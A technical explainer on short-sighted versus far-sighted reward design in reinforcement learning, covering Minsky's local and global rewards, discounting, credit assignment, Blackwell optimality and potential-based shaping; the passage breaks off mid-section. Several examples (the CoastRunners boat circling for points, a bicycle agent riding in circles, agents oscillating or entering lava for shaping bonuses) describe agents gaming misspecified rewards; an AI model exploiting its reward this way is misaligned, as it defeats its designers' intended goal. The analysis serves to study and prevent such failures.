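# Local or global rewards: short-sighted and far-sighted evaluation of actions in reinforcement learning

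## What makes a reward local or global?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The reward is a number that the environment or a person gives the agent after an action. Whoever designs the training has to decide whether that number should reflect what the action achieves at once or what eventually comes of it. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, made a closely related distinction in *Local Responsibility*, section 7.7 of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), and introduced the terms "local reward" and "global reward".

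His example is a wholesale store. Alice, the owner, asks her manager Bill to increase sales, and Bill tells the salesman Charles to sell more radios. Charles brings in a large order on profitable terms, but the firm fails to deliver because radios are in short supply. Alice has good reason to punish Bill, whose job was to check the inventory, but it is less clear what Charles deserves. He did what his supervisor asked and the shortage was not his fault, yet for Alice the order only disgraced the firm. A local scheme rewards each agent that helps to achieve its supervisor's goal, so Bill rewards Charles. A global scheme rewards only agents that help to achieve the top-level goal, so Charles gets no reward.

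Minsky saw drawbacks in both schemes. The local scheme is easy to build, since each reward depends only on an agent and its supervisor. It also lets a system learn many things at once, because each agent can keep improving at its own task whatever the others are doing. The global scheme needs machinery that can trace an unbroken chain of accomplished subgoals from Charles's action up to Alice's purpose. If the chain breaks, the agent gets no reward and often learns nothing from the experience, so learning is slow. But the global scheme leads to what Minsky called more "responsible" behaviour. Charles might learn, in time, to check the inventory himself instead of slavishly obeying Bill. Minsky thought this caution appropriate where mistakes are very dangerous or where the system has plenty of time. He argued from how the two schemes work and offered no experiments.

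He added that learning only whether the whole task succeeded teaches too little. Someone building a tower of blocks may need to push one block aside to make room for another. If the builder concluded that pushing is good in general, they would never finish another tower. They have to credit pushing specifically as a way to make room for a block.

The same conflict arises between the earlier and later moves of a single learner, as Minsky found with the Snarc, a machine he built from forty simple agents with more or less random connections. He describes it in *Reinforcement and Reward*, the section just before the story of the radios. After each success, a reward made every agent more likely to activate the same agents again. The Snarc learned easy problems quickly but never learned hard ones. In a complicated maze, an agent might suggest a good direction at one moment and a bad one at another,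 and the reward at the end strengthened both suggestions, so they tended to cancel out. Rewarding only the last few moments before success would avoid this, but the machine could then learn only problems with short solutions. Rewarding a longer stretch reinforces bad moves along with good ones and erases things the machine had learned before.

### The terms and their formulas

Modern reinforcement learning has an exact vocabulary for this dilemma, and OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* sets out most of it. A state, s, is a complete description of the situation. An action, a, is what the agent does there. A policy, π, is the rule by which the agent picks its actions; π(a|s) is the probability that it picks a in state s. The reward for one step is

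r = R(s, a, s′),

a number that may depend on the state, the action and the next state s′. If r₀ is the reward for the action the agent takes now, r₁ the reward for its next action, and so on, then the return is the sum

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1, and a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ. Discounting is used partly for convenience, since an infinite sum of rewards may not converge, but the discounted sum always does if γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. γ also determines how much future rewards matter. At γ = 0, only the first reward counts and the agent is myopic. As γ approaches 1, delay makes less difference to how much a reward counts.

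In *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, Barto (1995) describes the two extremes using terms from the engineer Paul Werbos. A "tactical" objective counts only immediate reward, while a "strategic" one also counts long-term consequences. Barto argues that because most moments bring no reward, a purely tactical learner has nothing from which to learn how to get reward later. He adds that pursuing immediate reward can put a better reward out of reach.

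Since the future is uncertain, an agent works with expected returns, and there are two of these. The value of a state is the return to expect from it under the agent's policy, and the value of an action is the return to expect if the agent takes that action first and then goes back to its policy:

V(s) = E[G | the agent starts in s and follows π]

Q(s, a) = E[G | the agent starts in s, takes a, then follows π]

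The two fit together step by step. The value of an action equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands next, Q(s, a) = E[r + γV(s′)]. The advantage of an action is the difference between them,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

and it measures how much better the action is than the policy's own average in that state.

Credit assignment is the problem that defeated the Snarc, that of working out which earlier actions produced a later result. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to a paper by Minsky of 1961 and give it a general form. Let K(c, a, g) be a measure of how much action a, taken in context c, influences goal g. The credit assignment problem is then to find, from experience, a function K̃ such that

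K̃(c, a, g) = K(c, a, g) for every context, action and goal.

The definition leaves open which K to use. Q and the advantage are two candidates, and Pignatelli and colleagues find that researchers who agree on the informal idea of credit measure quite different things. Their survey describes a trade-off between robustness and ease of learning. A causal measure of influence would remain valid if the environment changed, but it is very hard to learn from data. Q is easier to learn because it captures only a statistical association between actions and outcomes, but this also makes it brittle when the environment changes.

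### Take 1 now, or walk to 10

For example, an agent in state A can either take a reward of 1, which ends the episode, or walk through states B, C, D and E, where its only action is to keep going. The first four actions of the walk earn nothing, and the fifth, taken in E, earns 10.

With γ = 0, the agent compares only the immediate rewards, 1 for taking and 0 for walking, so it takes the 1. With γ = 0.9, taking is still worth 1 because that reward is immediate. Walking is worth 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.561 because the 10 arrives four steps after the first action, so the agent walks. The two options tie at some γ between 0 and 0.9. At γ = 0.9, the values of the states along the way are 7.29 for B, 8.1 for C, 9 for D and 10 for E.

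Now suppose the agent picks each option in A half the time. The value of A under this policy is the average of 1 and 6.561, which is 3.7805, and the advantage of walking is 6.561 − 3.7805 = 2.7805. From B onwards every advantage is zero, because each state has only one available action, so the value of that action equals the value of the state. All the credit for the reward of 10 therefore goes to the decision in A, four steps before the reward.

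Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, split the advantage up by delay, which shows exactly what discounting removes. For each delay k they ask how much the action changes the reward that the agent can expect k steps later:

χ(k) = E[rₖ | s, a] − E[rₖ | s]

The advantage is the discounted sum of these differences, χ(0) + γχ(1) + γ²χ(2) and so on. For the undecided agent that walks from A, the first difference is −0.5, because the agent gives up an even chance of getting 1. The next three are zero. The difference at delay four is +5, because an even chance of getting 10 has become a certainty. With γ = 0.9, the discounted differences add up to the same 2.7805. With γ = 0, only the −0.5 remains, so training would push the agent away from the better option.

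### Three choices that are easy to confuse

People call a training method short-sighted for at least three reasons. The reward may be for a single step when the designer cares about the final result. The objective may count only the next few rewards. Or the learner may wait only a few steps before it scores an action, and rely on an estimate of the rewards after that. A designer can change any one of these without changing the others.

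A longer horizon does not correct a reward for the wrong thing. Suppose two designers train chess programs with γ close to 1, and both wait until the game is over before they score any move. One rewards every captured piece, and the other rewards only winning. Both programs look far ahead, but the first may learn to lose games in which it captures many pieces, because only captures add to its total reward. Similarly, if Bill pays Charles by the order, Charles might, with a long enough horizon, cultivate customers for years and never check the stockroom. Rewarding the right result also does not make a learner far-sighted. In the walking example, the 10 is a reward for completing the route, but a myopic agent gives it no weight until the agent reaches E.

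The agent that takes the 1 and the agent that walks face the same states and rewards. They differ only in γ, which sets the optimisation horizon, meaning how far ahead the objective counts rewards. A common rule of thumb is that the horizon is 1/(1−γ) steps, so 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. This is also the discounted sum of a steady reward of 1 per step. Schulman and colleagues treat discounting as roughly equivalent to dropping effects far beyond the horizon. The weight on rewards falls gradually, however, and at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away still counts for about 35% of its undiscounted value.

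The third choice is the evaluation window, the number of steps of actual reward that the learner collects before it scores an action. With a window of k steps the score is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ),

where the last term is the learner's current estimate of everything still to come. Keep γ at 0.9 and let a beginner, whose estimates all stand at zero, walk from A to B. With a window of one step it scores the move at 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, which makes taking the 1 look better. With a window of five steps it sees the 10 arrive and scores the same move at 6.561. The objective is the same in both cases.

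The first learner's mistake is also temporary, because a short window only delays the effect of later rewards on its estimates. Suppose it tries the walk now and then, and after each step overwrites its estimate for the state it just left with the new score. The first full walk sets the estimate for E to 10, the second sets D to 9, the third sets C to 8.1 and the fourth sets B to 7.29. On the fifth walk, the one-step window also scores the first step at 6.561. An agent with γ = 0 would still score that step at 0 after a thousand walks, because its short horizon makes it disregard later rewards.

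Many learners blend windows of different lengths. Schulman and colleagues take a weighted average of the scores from one step, two steps, three steps and so on, each minus the value of the starting state, with weights that shrink by a factor λ (lambda) for each extra step. At λ = 0 only the one-step score remains, and at λ = 1 the learner waits for the full return. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives 0.95 as a common starting point for λ. Schulman and colleagues write that γ and λ "serve different purposes", and only γ appears in the formula for V. If the learner's value estimates are exact, a λ below 1 introduces no systematic error, but a γ below 1 still does if the designer wants the undiscounted total.

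Designers set the window to suit the task. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games without knowing the rules in advance. For Go, chess and shogi, the researchers trained its value predictions to match the final result of the game, entered as a reward of −1, 0 or +1 at the last step. For Atari video games, where episodes are long and points come in along the way, they trained the predictions to match n steps of actual reward plus an estimate from the program's own search. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the window, because the kind of reward also changes.

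It can be hard to tell from a finished system how far ahead its designers meant it to look. OpenAI notes that practitioners often aim to maximise the undiscounted return but still use a discount factor, γ, when they estimate values. Schulman and colleagues, for example, state that their goal is to maximise the undiscounted total of rewards, and they use γ to make noisy estimates steadier, though this introduces some bias. A γ of 0.99 in a published method therefore need not mean that its designers care less about later rewards, even though training gives those rewards less weight.

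### Local to a moment, or local to a member of a team

Charles's firm has several people in it, so a reward can also be local in the sense that it concerns one member of a team rather than the team's joint score. A well-known example is the difference reward, Dᵢ = F(z) − F(z without i), where z is what all the members do and F is the joint score. Each member receives the amount by which the score would drop if its own contribution disappeared. Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simpler arrangement in which the joint score is the average of n individual rewards. They proved that a learner given only the average needs, in the worst case, a number of trials that grows roughly linearly with n. In the hard case they used, each agent has one right and one wrong action, and the average can take only n + 1 different values, so each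 trial gives little information about who chose well. For a city with 100,000 traffic lights, they estimate that learning would take on the order of 100,000 days of experience. That figure leaves out the constant and the logarithm in their bound, which strictly shows only that at least about 2,800 trials are needed. With access to the individual rewards, the requirement grows only with the logarithm of n, provided that each agent affects a limited number of neighbours, that the learner knows which ones, and that it explores every local situation often enough. In a simulated network of computers, a learner with local rewards needed about the same number of examples at every size they tried, up to more than 100 machines. They caution that this learner isn't guaranteed to find the best cooperative solution, which is the same worry Minsky had about Charles. The hard case in their proof lasts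 a single time step, so its difficulty doesn't come from delay. The discussion below is about locality in time, or how much of what comes after a single agent's action should count in judging that action.

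## When does a short-sighted agent choose as well as a far-sighted one?

If a short-sighted and a far-sighted agent both know every reward and the exact probability of every change of state, they have nothing left to learn, so they can differ only in what they maximise.

In some tasks, a short-sighted agent always chooses as well as a far-sighted one. Suppose a program picks a treatment for each patient who comes to a clinic with a sprained ankle, and its reward depends on how well the treatment works. Its choice affects that patient but not who comes in next. In this kind of task, called a contextual bandit, the future part of an action's value, γE[V(s′)], is the same for every action the agent could take in s. The action with the highest immediate reward is therefore best for any γ, including γ = 0.

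When actions influence later states, they can differ in future reward, and the agent may have to give up some reward now to reach a better state. A myopic agent never does this. It still chooses well if the action with the highest immediate reward also leads to the best state, as when a shopkeeper's friendliness increases sales today and brings customers back next year. It chooses worse than a far-sighted agent only if another action gives less immediate reward but leads to a state whose extra value, discounted at the rate the designer cares about, exceeds the immediate reward given up.

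### Where the choice flips

In the walking example, the prize of 10 is delayed by four steps, so walking is worth 10γ⁴ and beats taking the reward of 1 if γ > 10^(−1/4), or about 0.56. Every γ above this threshold produces the same behaviour, so an agent with γ = 0.6, whose horizon is only 2.5 steps by the usual rule of thumb, chooses as well as one with γ = 0.999.

The flip point moves towards 1 as the delay grows. For the same tenfold prize delayed by d steps, it is 10^(−1/d), or about 0.977 for 100 steps and 0.9977 for 1,000. These values correspond to horizons, 1/(1−γ), of about 44 and 435 steps. For long delays, the required horizon is roughly d/ln 10, or 43% of the delay. A smaller prize requires a longer horizon, about 1.44 times the delay if the distant reward is 2 instead of 10.

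Now let the task repeat forever. Whenever the agent takes the 1 or collects the 10, it finds itself back in A. Taking earns 1 on every step and is worth 1/(1−γ). Walking earns 10 on every fifth step and is worth 10γ⁴/(1−γ⁵). After multiplying both by 1−γ⁵, walking wins if

10γ⁴ > 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴,

which holds for γ above about 0.74. The threshold has risen because walking now costs more. In the single episode the agent gave up one reward of 1, but here it gives up five of them on every lap. An agent with γ = 0.65 would walk if the choice came once and take the 1 if it kept coming back, although the prize and the delay are the same in both cases.

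### The last flip

Raising γ beyond 0.74 does not change the best choice in the repeating walk again. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every task with finitely many states and actions has such a threshold, above which some policy is best for every γ below 1. This policy is now called Blackwell-optimal. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines the proof. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a task made up of states, actions and rewards.) The value of a fixed policy in a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, such as 10γ⁴/(1−γ⁵). The difference between the values of two policies is also such a ratio, so unless the policies are always equally good, they tie at only finitely many values of γ. Since there are finitely many policies and states to compare, there is a highest γ below 1 at which a tie occurs. Above it,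 the ranking of the policies does not change, so the best policy stays the same.

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the threshold above which every policy that is optimal for γ is also Blackwell-optimal. In the repeating walk it is 0.74. They also give an upper limit on this threshold for any finite task, calculated from the number of states, the size of the rewards and the precision of the numbers in the task. This limit is very loose. For the repeating walk, with five states and whole-number rewards up to 10, it guarantees only that the threshold is more than about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵² below 1.

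Below the critical point, a higher γ can make the agent choose worse. In a simplified version of an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, the agent can take 1 now, or it can get nothing now, gain 6 on the next step and lose 8 on the step after that. The second plan is worth 6γ − 8γ², which is more than 1 only if γ lies between 1/4 and 1/2. An agent with γ = 0 takes the 1. With γ = 0.4 it chooses the second plan, because it gives too little weight to the loss, and with γ = 0.9 it takes the 1 again. Here the myopic agent chooses as well as the far-sighted one and better than the agent with γ = 0.4. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the best policy can switch back and forth any number of times as γ rises, even in a task with only two policies. A designer who raises γ a little and sees no improvement, or even worse results, therefore can't conclude that foresight is useless in that task.

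One way to avoid choosing γ is to maximise the average reward per step over an endless run:

g = lim (1/T) E[r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁], with t = T, as T grows without limit.

In the repeating walk, taking the 1 earns an average of 1 per step and walking to the 10 earns an average of 2. A Blackwell-optimal policy always has the highest possible average reward, but a policy with the highest average need not be Blackwell-optimal, because rewards earned over a finite time don't affect the long-run average. If the agent faces the choice in A only once and earns nothing afterwards, both options average zero. Average reward is also harder to compute with. When γ is below 1, each round of updates to the value estimates reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (Roger, Qian and colleagues, 2026) explains that without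 discounting the errors may not shrink, and that whether they do depends on how quickly the influence of the starting state fades.

Blackwell's theorem also needs the number of states to be finite. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes a task with infinitely many states, in which an agent can cash in once, at any step k, for a reward of (k−1)/k. Because the reward grows slightly with each step, an agent that lives for m steps and maximises its total reward waits until the last one. If it lives forever, it never cashes in and earns nothing. A discounting agent does cash in, because waiting another step increases the discounted reward only while k² < 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9 it stops at step 4 and gets 0.75, and with γ = 0.99 it can stop at step 10 and get 0.9. The wait keeps growing as γ approaches 1, so there is no value of γ above which the best policy stays the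 same. An agent that always maximises the sum of its next two rewards also never cashes in. At every step it prefers to wait once and then cash in, but at the next step it makes the same calculation and waits again.

### Why no discount factor is safe for every task

Every finite task has a last flip, but it can be arbitrarily close to 1. Denis (2019) studies long tasks with sparse rewards in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, a self-described work in progress. The agent starts at one end of a row of states, where it can stay and collect a small reward ε on every step. At the other end, H steps away, it can collect 1 on every step forever. The states in between give no reward. Staying is worth ε/(1−γ) and walking to the other end is worth γᴴ/(1−γ), so the agent stays if ε > γᴴ.

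With γ = 0.99 and H = 1,000, γᴴ is about 0.00004. A reward of 0.00005 per step is then enough to keep the agent from walking to a place where the reward is 20,000 times as large. For any γ below 1, a long enough row has the same effect. Hutter notes that a horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but certainly not for chess.

A designer who knows the distance and both rewards can calculate a discount factor γ that works. Denis proves that knowing only two of the three isn't enough. For any γ the designer picks, there is a task consistent with the two known values in which a policy that is optimal under that γ earns less than the best average reward. So no single value, such as 0.99, works for every task. This is a worst-case result, though, and a designer often knows roughly how long a task takes.

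An agent with γ just above the threshold can still choose the worse policy if its estimates are slightly off, because the two policies have almost equal values there. Denis ran a learning algorithm on a small task of this kind with a threshold of about 0.847. With γ barely above the threshold and an error tolerance of 0.05, the agent chose the small reward in all five runs. With γ = 0.85, it found the better policy in all five, even with a looser tolerance of 0.1.

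Denis also suggests that a low γ may explain some behaviour that people blame on a faulty reward. OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and the boat drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A higher γ could fix this only if finishing earned more reward in the long run than circling.

### How much a short horizon can cost

Suppose the designer cares about rewards discounted at γ_eval, but the agent maximises them at some lower γ. If every reward lies between 0 and R_max, the agent's policy falls short of the best one by at most

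R_max(γ_eval − γ)/((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)).

Denis takes this limit from earlier work, and it is easy to derive. It equals R_max × [1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ)], the largest reward multiplied by the difference between the two horizons. No policy's value can drop by more than this when γ replaces γ_eval, so under γ the truly best policy is still worth at least its true value minus this amount. The agent picks a policy worth at least as much under γ, and going back to γ_eval cannot lower that policy's value, because no reward is negative. The agent's total loss therefore cannot exceed this limit.

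For γ = 0.9, γ_eval = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the limit on the loss is 100 − 10 = 90. No policy can be worth more than 100, so the limit allows a loss of up to 90% of the maximum possible value.

Some tasks come close to this limit. Suppose an agent chooses once between two options. The first gives a reward of 1 per step for seven steps, then nothing. The second gives nothing for seven steps, then 1 per step forever. At γ = 0.9 they are worth about 5.2 and 4.8, so the agent chooses the first. At γ_eval = 0.99 they are worth about 6.8 and 93.2, so the agent loses 86.4, close to the limit of 90. In the repeating walk, the limit is 900 because R_max is 10, but an agent with γ = 0.9 loses nothing because both discount factors are above 0.74.

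The formula is so pessimistic because the only fact about the task it contains is the largest reward. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, looked for features of the task that reduce the true loss when a planner with an accurate model uses a shorter horizon than the task specifies, as planners often do to save computation. (When the agent has to estimate the model from limited data, a shorter horizon can even improve its choices.) Jiang and colleagues found such features in the rewards alone, in the way actions change the state, and in the interaction between the two. They proved bounds on the loss based on these features, showed that some of the bounds are tight, and checked the pattern on randomly generated tasks. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (2024) also criticises earlier bounds as loose because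 they ignore the structure of the task, and extends the structural approach to agents that see only part of the state.

The case γ = 0 is simple enough to work out directly and shows how such features help. Let δ be the most that the choice of action can shift the probabilities of the next state, from 0 for no influence to 1 for complete control. Let κ be the gap in value between the best and the worst state, for an agent that acts optimally at γ_eval. A myopic agent gives up no immediate reward, so one choice can cost it at most γ_eval × δ × κ in future value. Over a whole run the loss is at most

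γ_eval δκ/(1 − γ_eval).

With γ_eval = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and κ = 5, this comes to 4.95, where the general limit for γ = 0 would be 99. If δ is zero, the task is a contextual bandit and the loss disappears. κ is small if rewards hardly vary from state to state, or if the agent can get from any state to a good one within a few steps, since a bad state then delays it only briefly. In Denis's row of states, neither δ nor κ is small, because each action fully determines the next state and the far end is worth far more than the near end.

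### Lookahead in benchmark tasks

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) examines how many tasks need only a shallow search. It covers 155 tasks from three popular benchmarks: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on the video games of Procgen and 33 on the small grid worlds of MiniGrid. For each task, a program listed every state the agent could reach, in some cases tens of millions, which let the researchers calculate the best actions exactly.

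They then considered a very simple planner. It tries every possible sequence of k actions, where k is its lookahead depth, follows each sequence with random play until the episode ends, and averages the total reward over many such trials. It takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average, then repeats the procedure from the next state. At a depth of one, the planner's choices were optimal in 104 of the 155 tasks (67%) if it averaged over enough random play. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 95 of the tasks, and a depth of one was enough in 80 of those. Nearly all of the 155 tasks needed only a very small depth.

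This planner searches only a few steps ahead, but its objective is far-sighted because the random play runs to the end of the episode and every reward along the way counts in full. In the single walk from A to the reward of 10, a depth of one is enough, because an agent that sets out always arrives. If the agent could also quit for nothing in B, C, D and E, a random walker would continue through all four states with probability 1/16. The planner would then value setting out at 0.625 and take the reward of 1 instead. With a depth of two, it would also plan the move out of B, which would double the value to 1.25, so it would set out.

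Laidlaw and colleagues compare this planner with one that ignores every reward after its window. Suppose each correct action in a task earns one point. If the agent gets each point immediately, a window of one step is enough. If all the points arrive at the end, the window has to cover the whole task, but a lookahead depth of one still works, because random play after a correct first action ends with more points on average. The researchers also combined lookahead depth with the amount of random play needed for a reliable average, and this combined measure was smaller than the required window in 82% of the tasks. The figure of two-thirds therefore means that in many benchmark tasks even a crude estimate of the later rewards ranks the next actions correctly. It doesn't estimate how often γ = 0 would be enough.

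The tasks were also simpler than many real ones. None involved chance after the start, and the researchers cut episodes to between 10 and 200 steps to keep the number of states manageable. In nearly all the Atari tasks, one step lasted 30 frames, about half a second of play, so even a single step covered a fair amount of action. Laidlaw and colleagues also ran a learning version of the planner on seven full-length Atari games, which have too many states to list. They compared it with PPO and DQN, another standard algorithm. It did better than both in two games and better than one of them in three more.

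## How can a delayed outcome be turned into an immediate reward?

In the walking example, a myopic agent takes the 1 because its first step towards the 10 earns nothing. A designer who can't lengthen the agent's horizon, or doesn't want to, can pay it for that first step instead. The right payment follows from the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V*(s) = max E[r + γV*(s′)],

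where the maximum is over the actions available in s, and the asterisk marks values under the best policy. The equation folds everything after the next step into one number, V*(s′), which an agent can look up as soon as it arrives in s′. At γ = 0.9, B is worth 7.29, so in A the agent only has to compare 1 with 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.561. An agent that receives r + γV*(s′) as its reward can therefore disregard all later rewards and still choose the best action in every state.

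Anyone who knows V* has already solved the task, so in practice the designer must use an estimate, which may come from a rule of thumb, a person or a network trained on past episodes. The harm done by a bad estimate depends on how the designer adds it to the reward and how far ahead the agent looks.

### Rewards for progress

Designers often reward signs of progress instead of using a value function. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward whenever it headed towards the goal, but heading away from it cost nothing. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned a reward on part of each circle and could ride the rest without being punished.

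Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a row of four states that leads to a goal. Each move along the row gives a reward of −1, and the final move into the goal gives 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move forward along the row, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so every round trip gains 1. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more reward than one that heads for the goal. Discounting limits the gain but doesn't always remove the incentive to go back and forth. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) works out a similar case in a small grid world at γ = 0.99, where moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells has a return of about 2.0, which is of the same order as the return for reaching the goal.

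The remedy is to charge the agent for going back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to each reward the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along Klassen's row and no discounting, each step forward adds 3 to the reward and each step back subtracts 3. A round trip now has a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added any extra reward.

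This method, potential-based shaping, never changes which policy is best, whatever numbers the designer picks for Φ. To see why, follow an agent for n steps, from s₀ to sₙ, and add up its discounted bonuses:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later step. Only the two ends remain:

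γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The first term disappears if the episode ends in sₙ and the designer sets Φ to zero there, or if the task goes on forever, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. The total bonus is then −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. Every policy's value in a given state changes by the same amount, so the order of the policies stays the same. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies therefore also stay near-optimal.

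The condition at the end of the episode matters. Suppose the designer of the walking example leaves a potential of 20 on the end state. At γ = 0.9, ignoring the −Φ(A) that both actions share, taking is now worth 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. Walking is worth 6.561 + 0.9⁵ × 20, or about 18.37, because the agent collects the 20 four steps later, so even a far-sighted agent would take the 1.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus not based on a potential makes a worse policy look best in some tasks, so a designer who uses such a bonus has to know something more about the task. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to such bonuses.

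Potential-based shaping can still change how fast an agent learns. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial Q-values come from the potential. For the learners he considers, a good potential therefore gives the agent better initial estimates, and experience gradually corrects the poor estimates that come from a bad one.

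### The potential that makes foresight unnecessary

If the designer sets Φ = V*, the expected shaped reward is

E[r + γV*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = A*(s, a),

the advantage of the action under the best policy. This is zero for the best action in each state and negative for any worse one. An agent with γ = 0 that maximises the shaped reward therefore acts optimally, however long the real consequences take to arrive.

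In the walking example at γ = 0.9, with Φ = 0 at the end, the shaped rewards in A are

taking: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 6.561 = −5.561,

walking: 0 + 0.9 × 7.29 − 6.561 = 0.

The myopic agent now walks. Each later step also earns zero, including the last one, where a penalty of 10 for leaving E cancels the environment's reward of 10. The first reward therefore reflects the whole consequence of the choice.

This works only because the bonus uses a different discount factor from the agent's. If the designer used the agent's own γ of 0 in F, the bonus would be −Φ(s) for every action and would not affect the agent's choice. Using 0.9 lets Φ influence that choice. But the proof that shaping is harmless assumes that the two discount factors are equal, so a bad potential can lead a myopic agent to choose worse actions.

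Suppose the potential is off by a constant factor c, so that Φ = c × V*. The shaped reward for taking is 1 − 6.561c, and for walking it is still zero. The myopic agent walks only if c is above 1/6.561, or about 0.152. An agent with γ = 0.9 values taking at 1 − 6.561c and walking at 6.561 − 6.561c, so it walks for every c, even a negative one.

Overestimates can do more damage. Suppose A has a third exit into a closet, where the only action ends the episode with no reward, and the designer mistakenly gives the closet a potential of 20 but sets the other potentials correctly. The myopic agent then receives 18 − 6.561 = 11.439 for entering the closet, so it goes in. An agent with γ = 0.9 also takes into account the 20 subtracted when it leaves. Discounted by one step, that is 18, which cancels the 18 it gained on entry.

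There is a limit to how much small errors can cost a myopic agent. If Φ is never more than ε away from V*, the error in γΦ(s′) is at most γε for each of the two actions the agent compares. Its choice can therefore have an advantage of −2γε at worst. By the telescoping argument with Φ = V*, the discounted sum of these advantages is exactly the agent's return minus the best possible return, on average. The total loss is then at most

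2γε/(1−γ).

For an error of 0.1, this is 1.8 at γ = 0.9 and 19.8 at γ = 0.99. The agent looks only one step ahead in both cases, but a task with a longer horizon requires a more accurate potential.

The myopic agent thus inherits the errors of whoever supplies Φ. The same is true if its rewards come from a human trainer whose praise works like a reported advantage, or from an overseer who forecasts how useful an action will be.

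A potential that looks reasonable can fail badly in this role. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* examines Φ = −b/B, where b is the length of the shortest path to the goal and B is a scaling constant. Some grid cells contain lava, which ends the episode. The potential is zero when the episode ends and negative before that, so the agent gets b/B for stepping into lava. This is more than it gets for the best step towards the goal whenever it is at least two steps from the goal. With straight-line distance in place of path length, an agent halfway to the goal gets about 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most about 0.12 for stepping towards the goal.

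For a far-sighted agent, lava is never the best choice, because the bonuses add up to the same total whether the episode ends in lava or at the goal. A myopic agent would go for the lava, because the potential is lower in every ordinary cell than at the end of the episode, even though the agent can still reach the goal from those cells.

The same potential also rewards the agent for standing still. If s′ = s, then F = −(1−γ)Φ(s), which at γ = 0.99 is 0.01b/B per step and is largest far from the goal. Adding 1 to the potential in every ordinary cell turns this bonus into a penalty, and the bonus for entering lava into a penalty of 1 − b/B. But the last step into the goal then also carries a penalty of 1 − 1/B, which weakens the reward for success. These bonuses and penalties don't change the best policy for an agent with the matching discount factor. They can still affect PPO, the standard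 algorithm that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, because PPO learns from rescaled single-step rewards and from sums that give little weight to distant steps.

Designers can build better potentials if they know something about the task. In one experiment in Klassen's slides, an agent crosses an open grid and receives a reward of −1 per step. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise, so the agent makes roughly 0.8 steps of progress per move. The potential is therefore −d/0.8, where d is the number of steps to the goal if every move succeeds. In an open grid, this potential would steer even a myopic agent toward the goal. If a wall blocked the way, a myopic agent could get stuck behind it, while a far-sighted one could learn to go around.

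### Shortening the horizon by degrees

A designer can also give the agent a horizon between a single step and the full one. Let the designer's discount factor be γ, let the agent use a smaller one, g, and add the bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as before. The bonuses no longer cancel completely, because each credit of γΦ(s′) is followed one step later by a charge of Φ(s′), which the agent discounts by g. Apart from the fixed −Φ(s₀), this leaves (γ − g)Φ(s′) at each step. The agent behaves as if it received the original rewards plus this remainder, which makes up for the part of the future that its shorter horizon leaves out.

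Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, build a training method on this remainder. They start with a heuristic h(s), a guess at V*(s), and a mixing coefficient between 0 and 1, written m below. The agent then learns in an altered task with

reward r + (1 − m)γE[h(s′)] and discount factor mγ.

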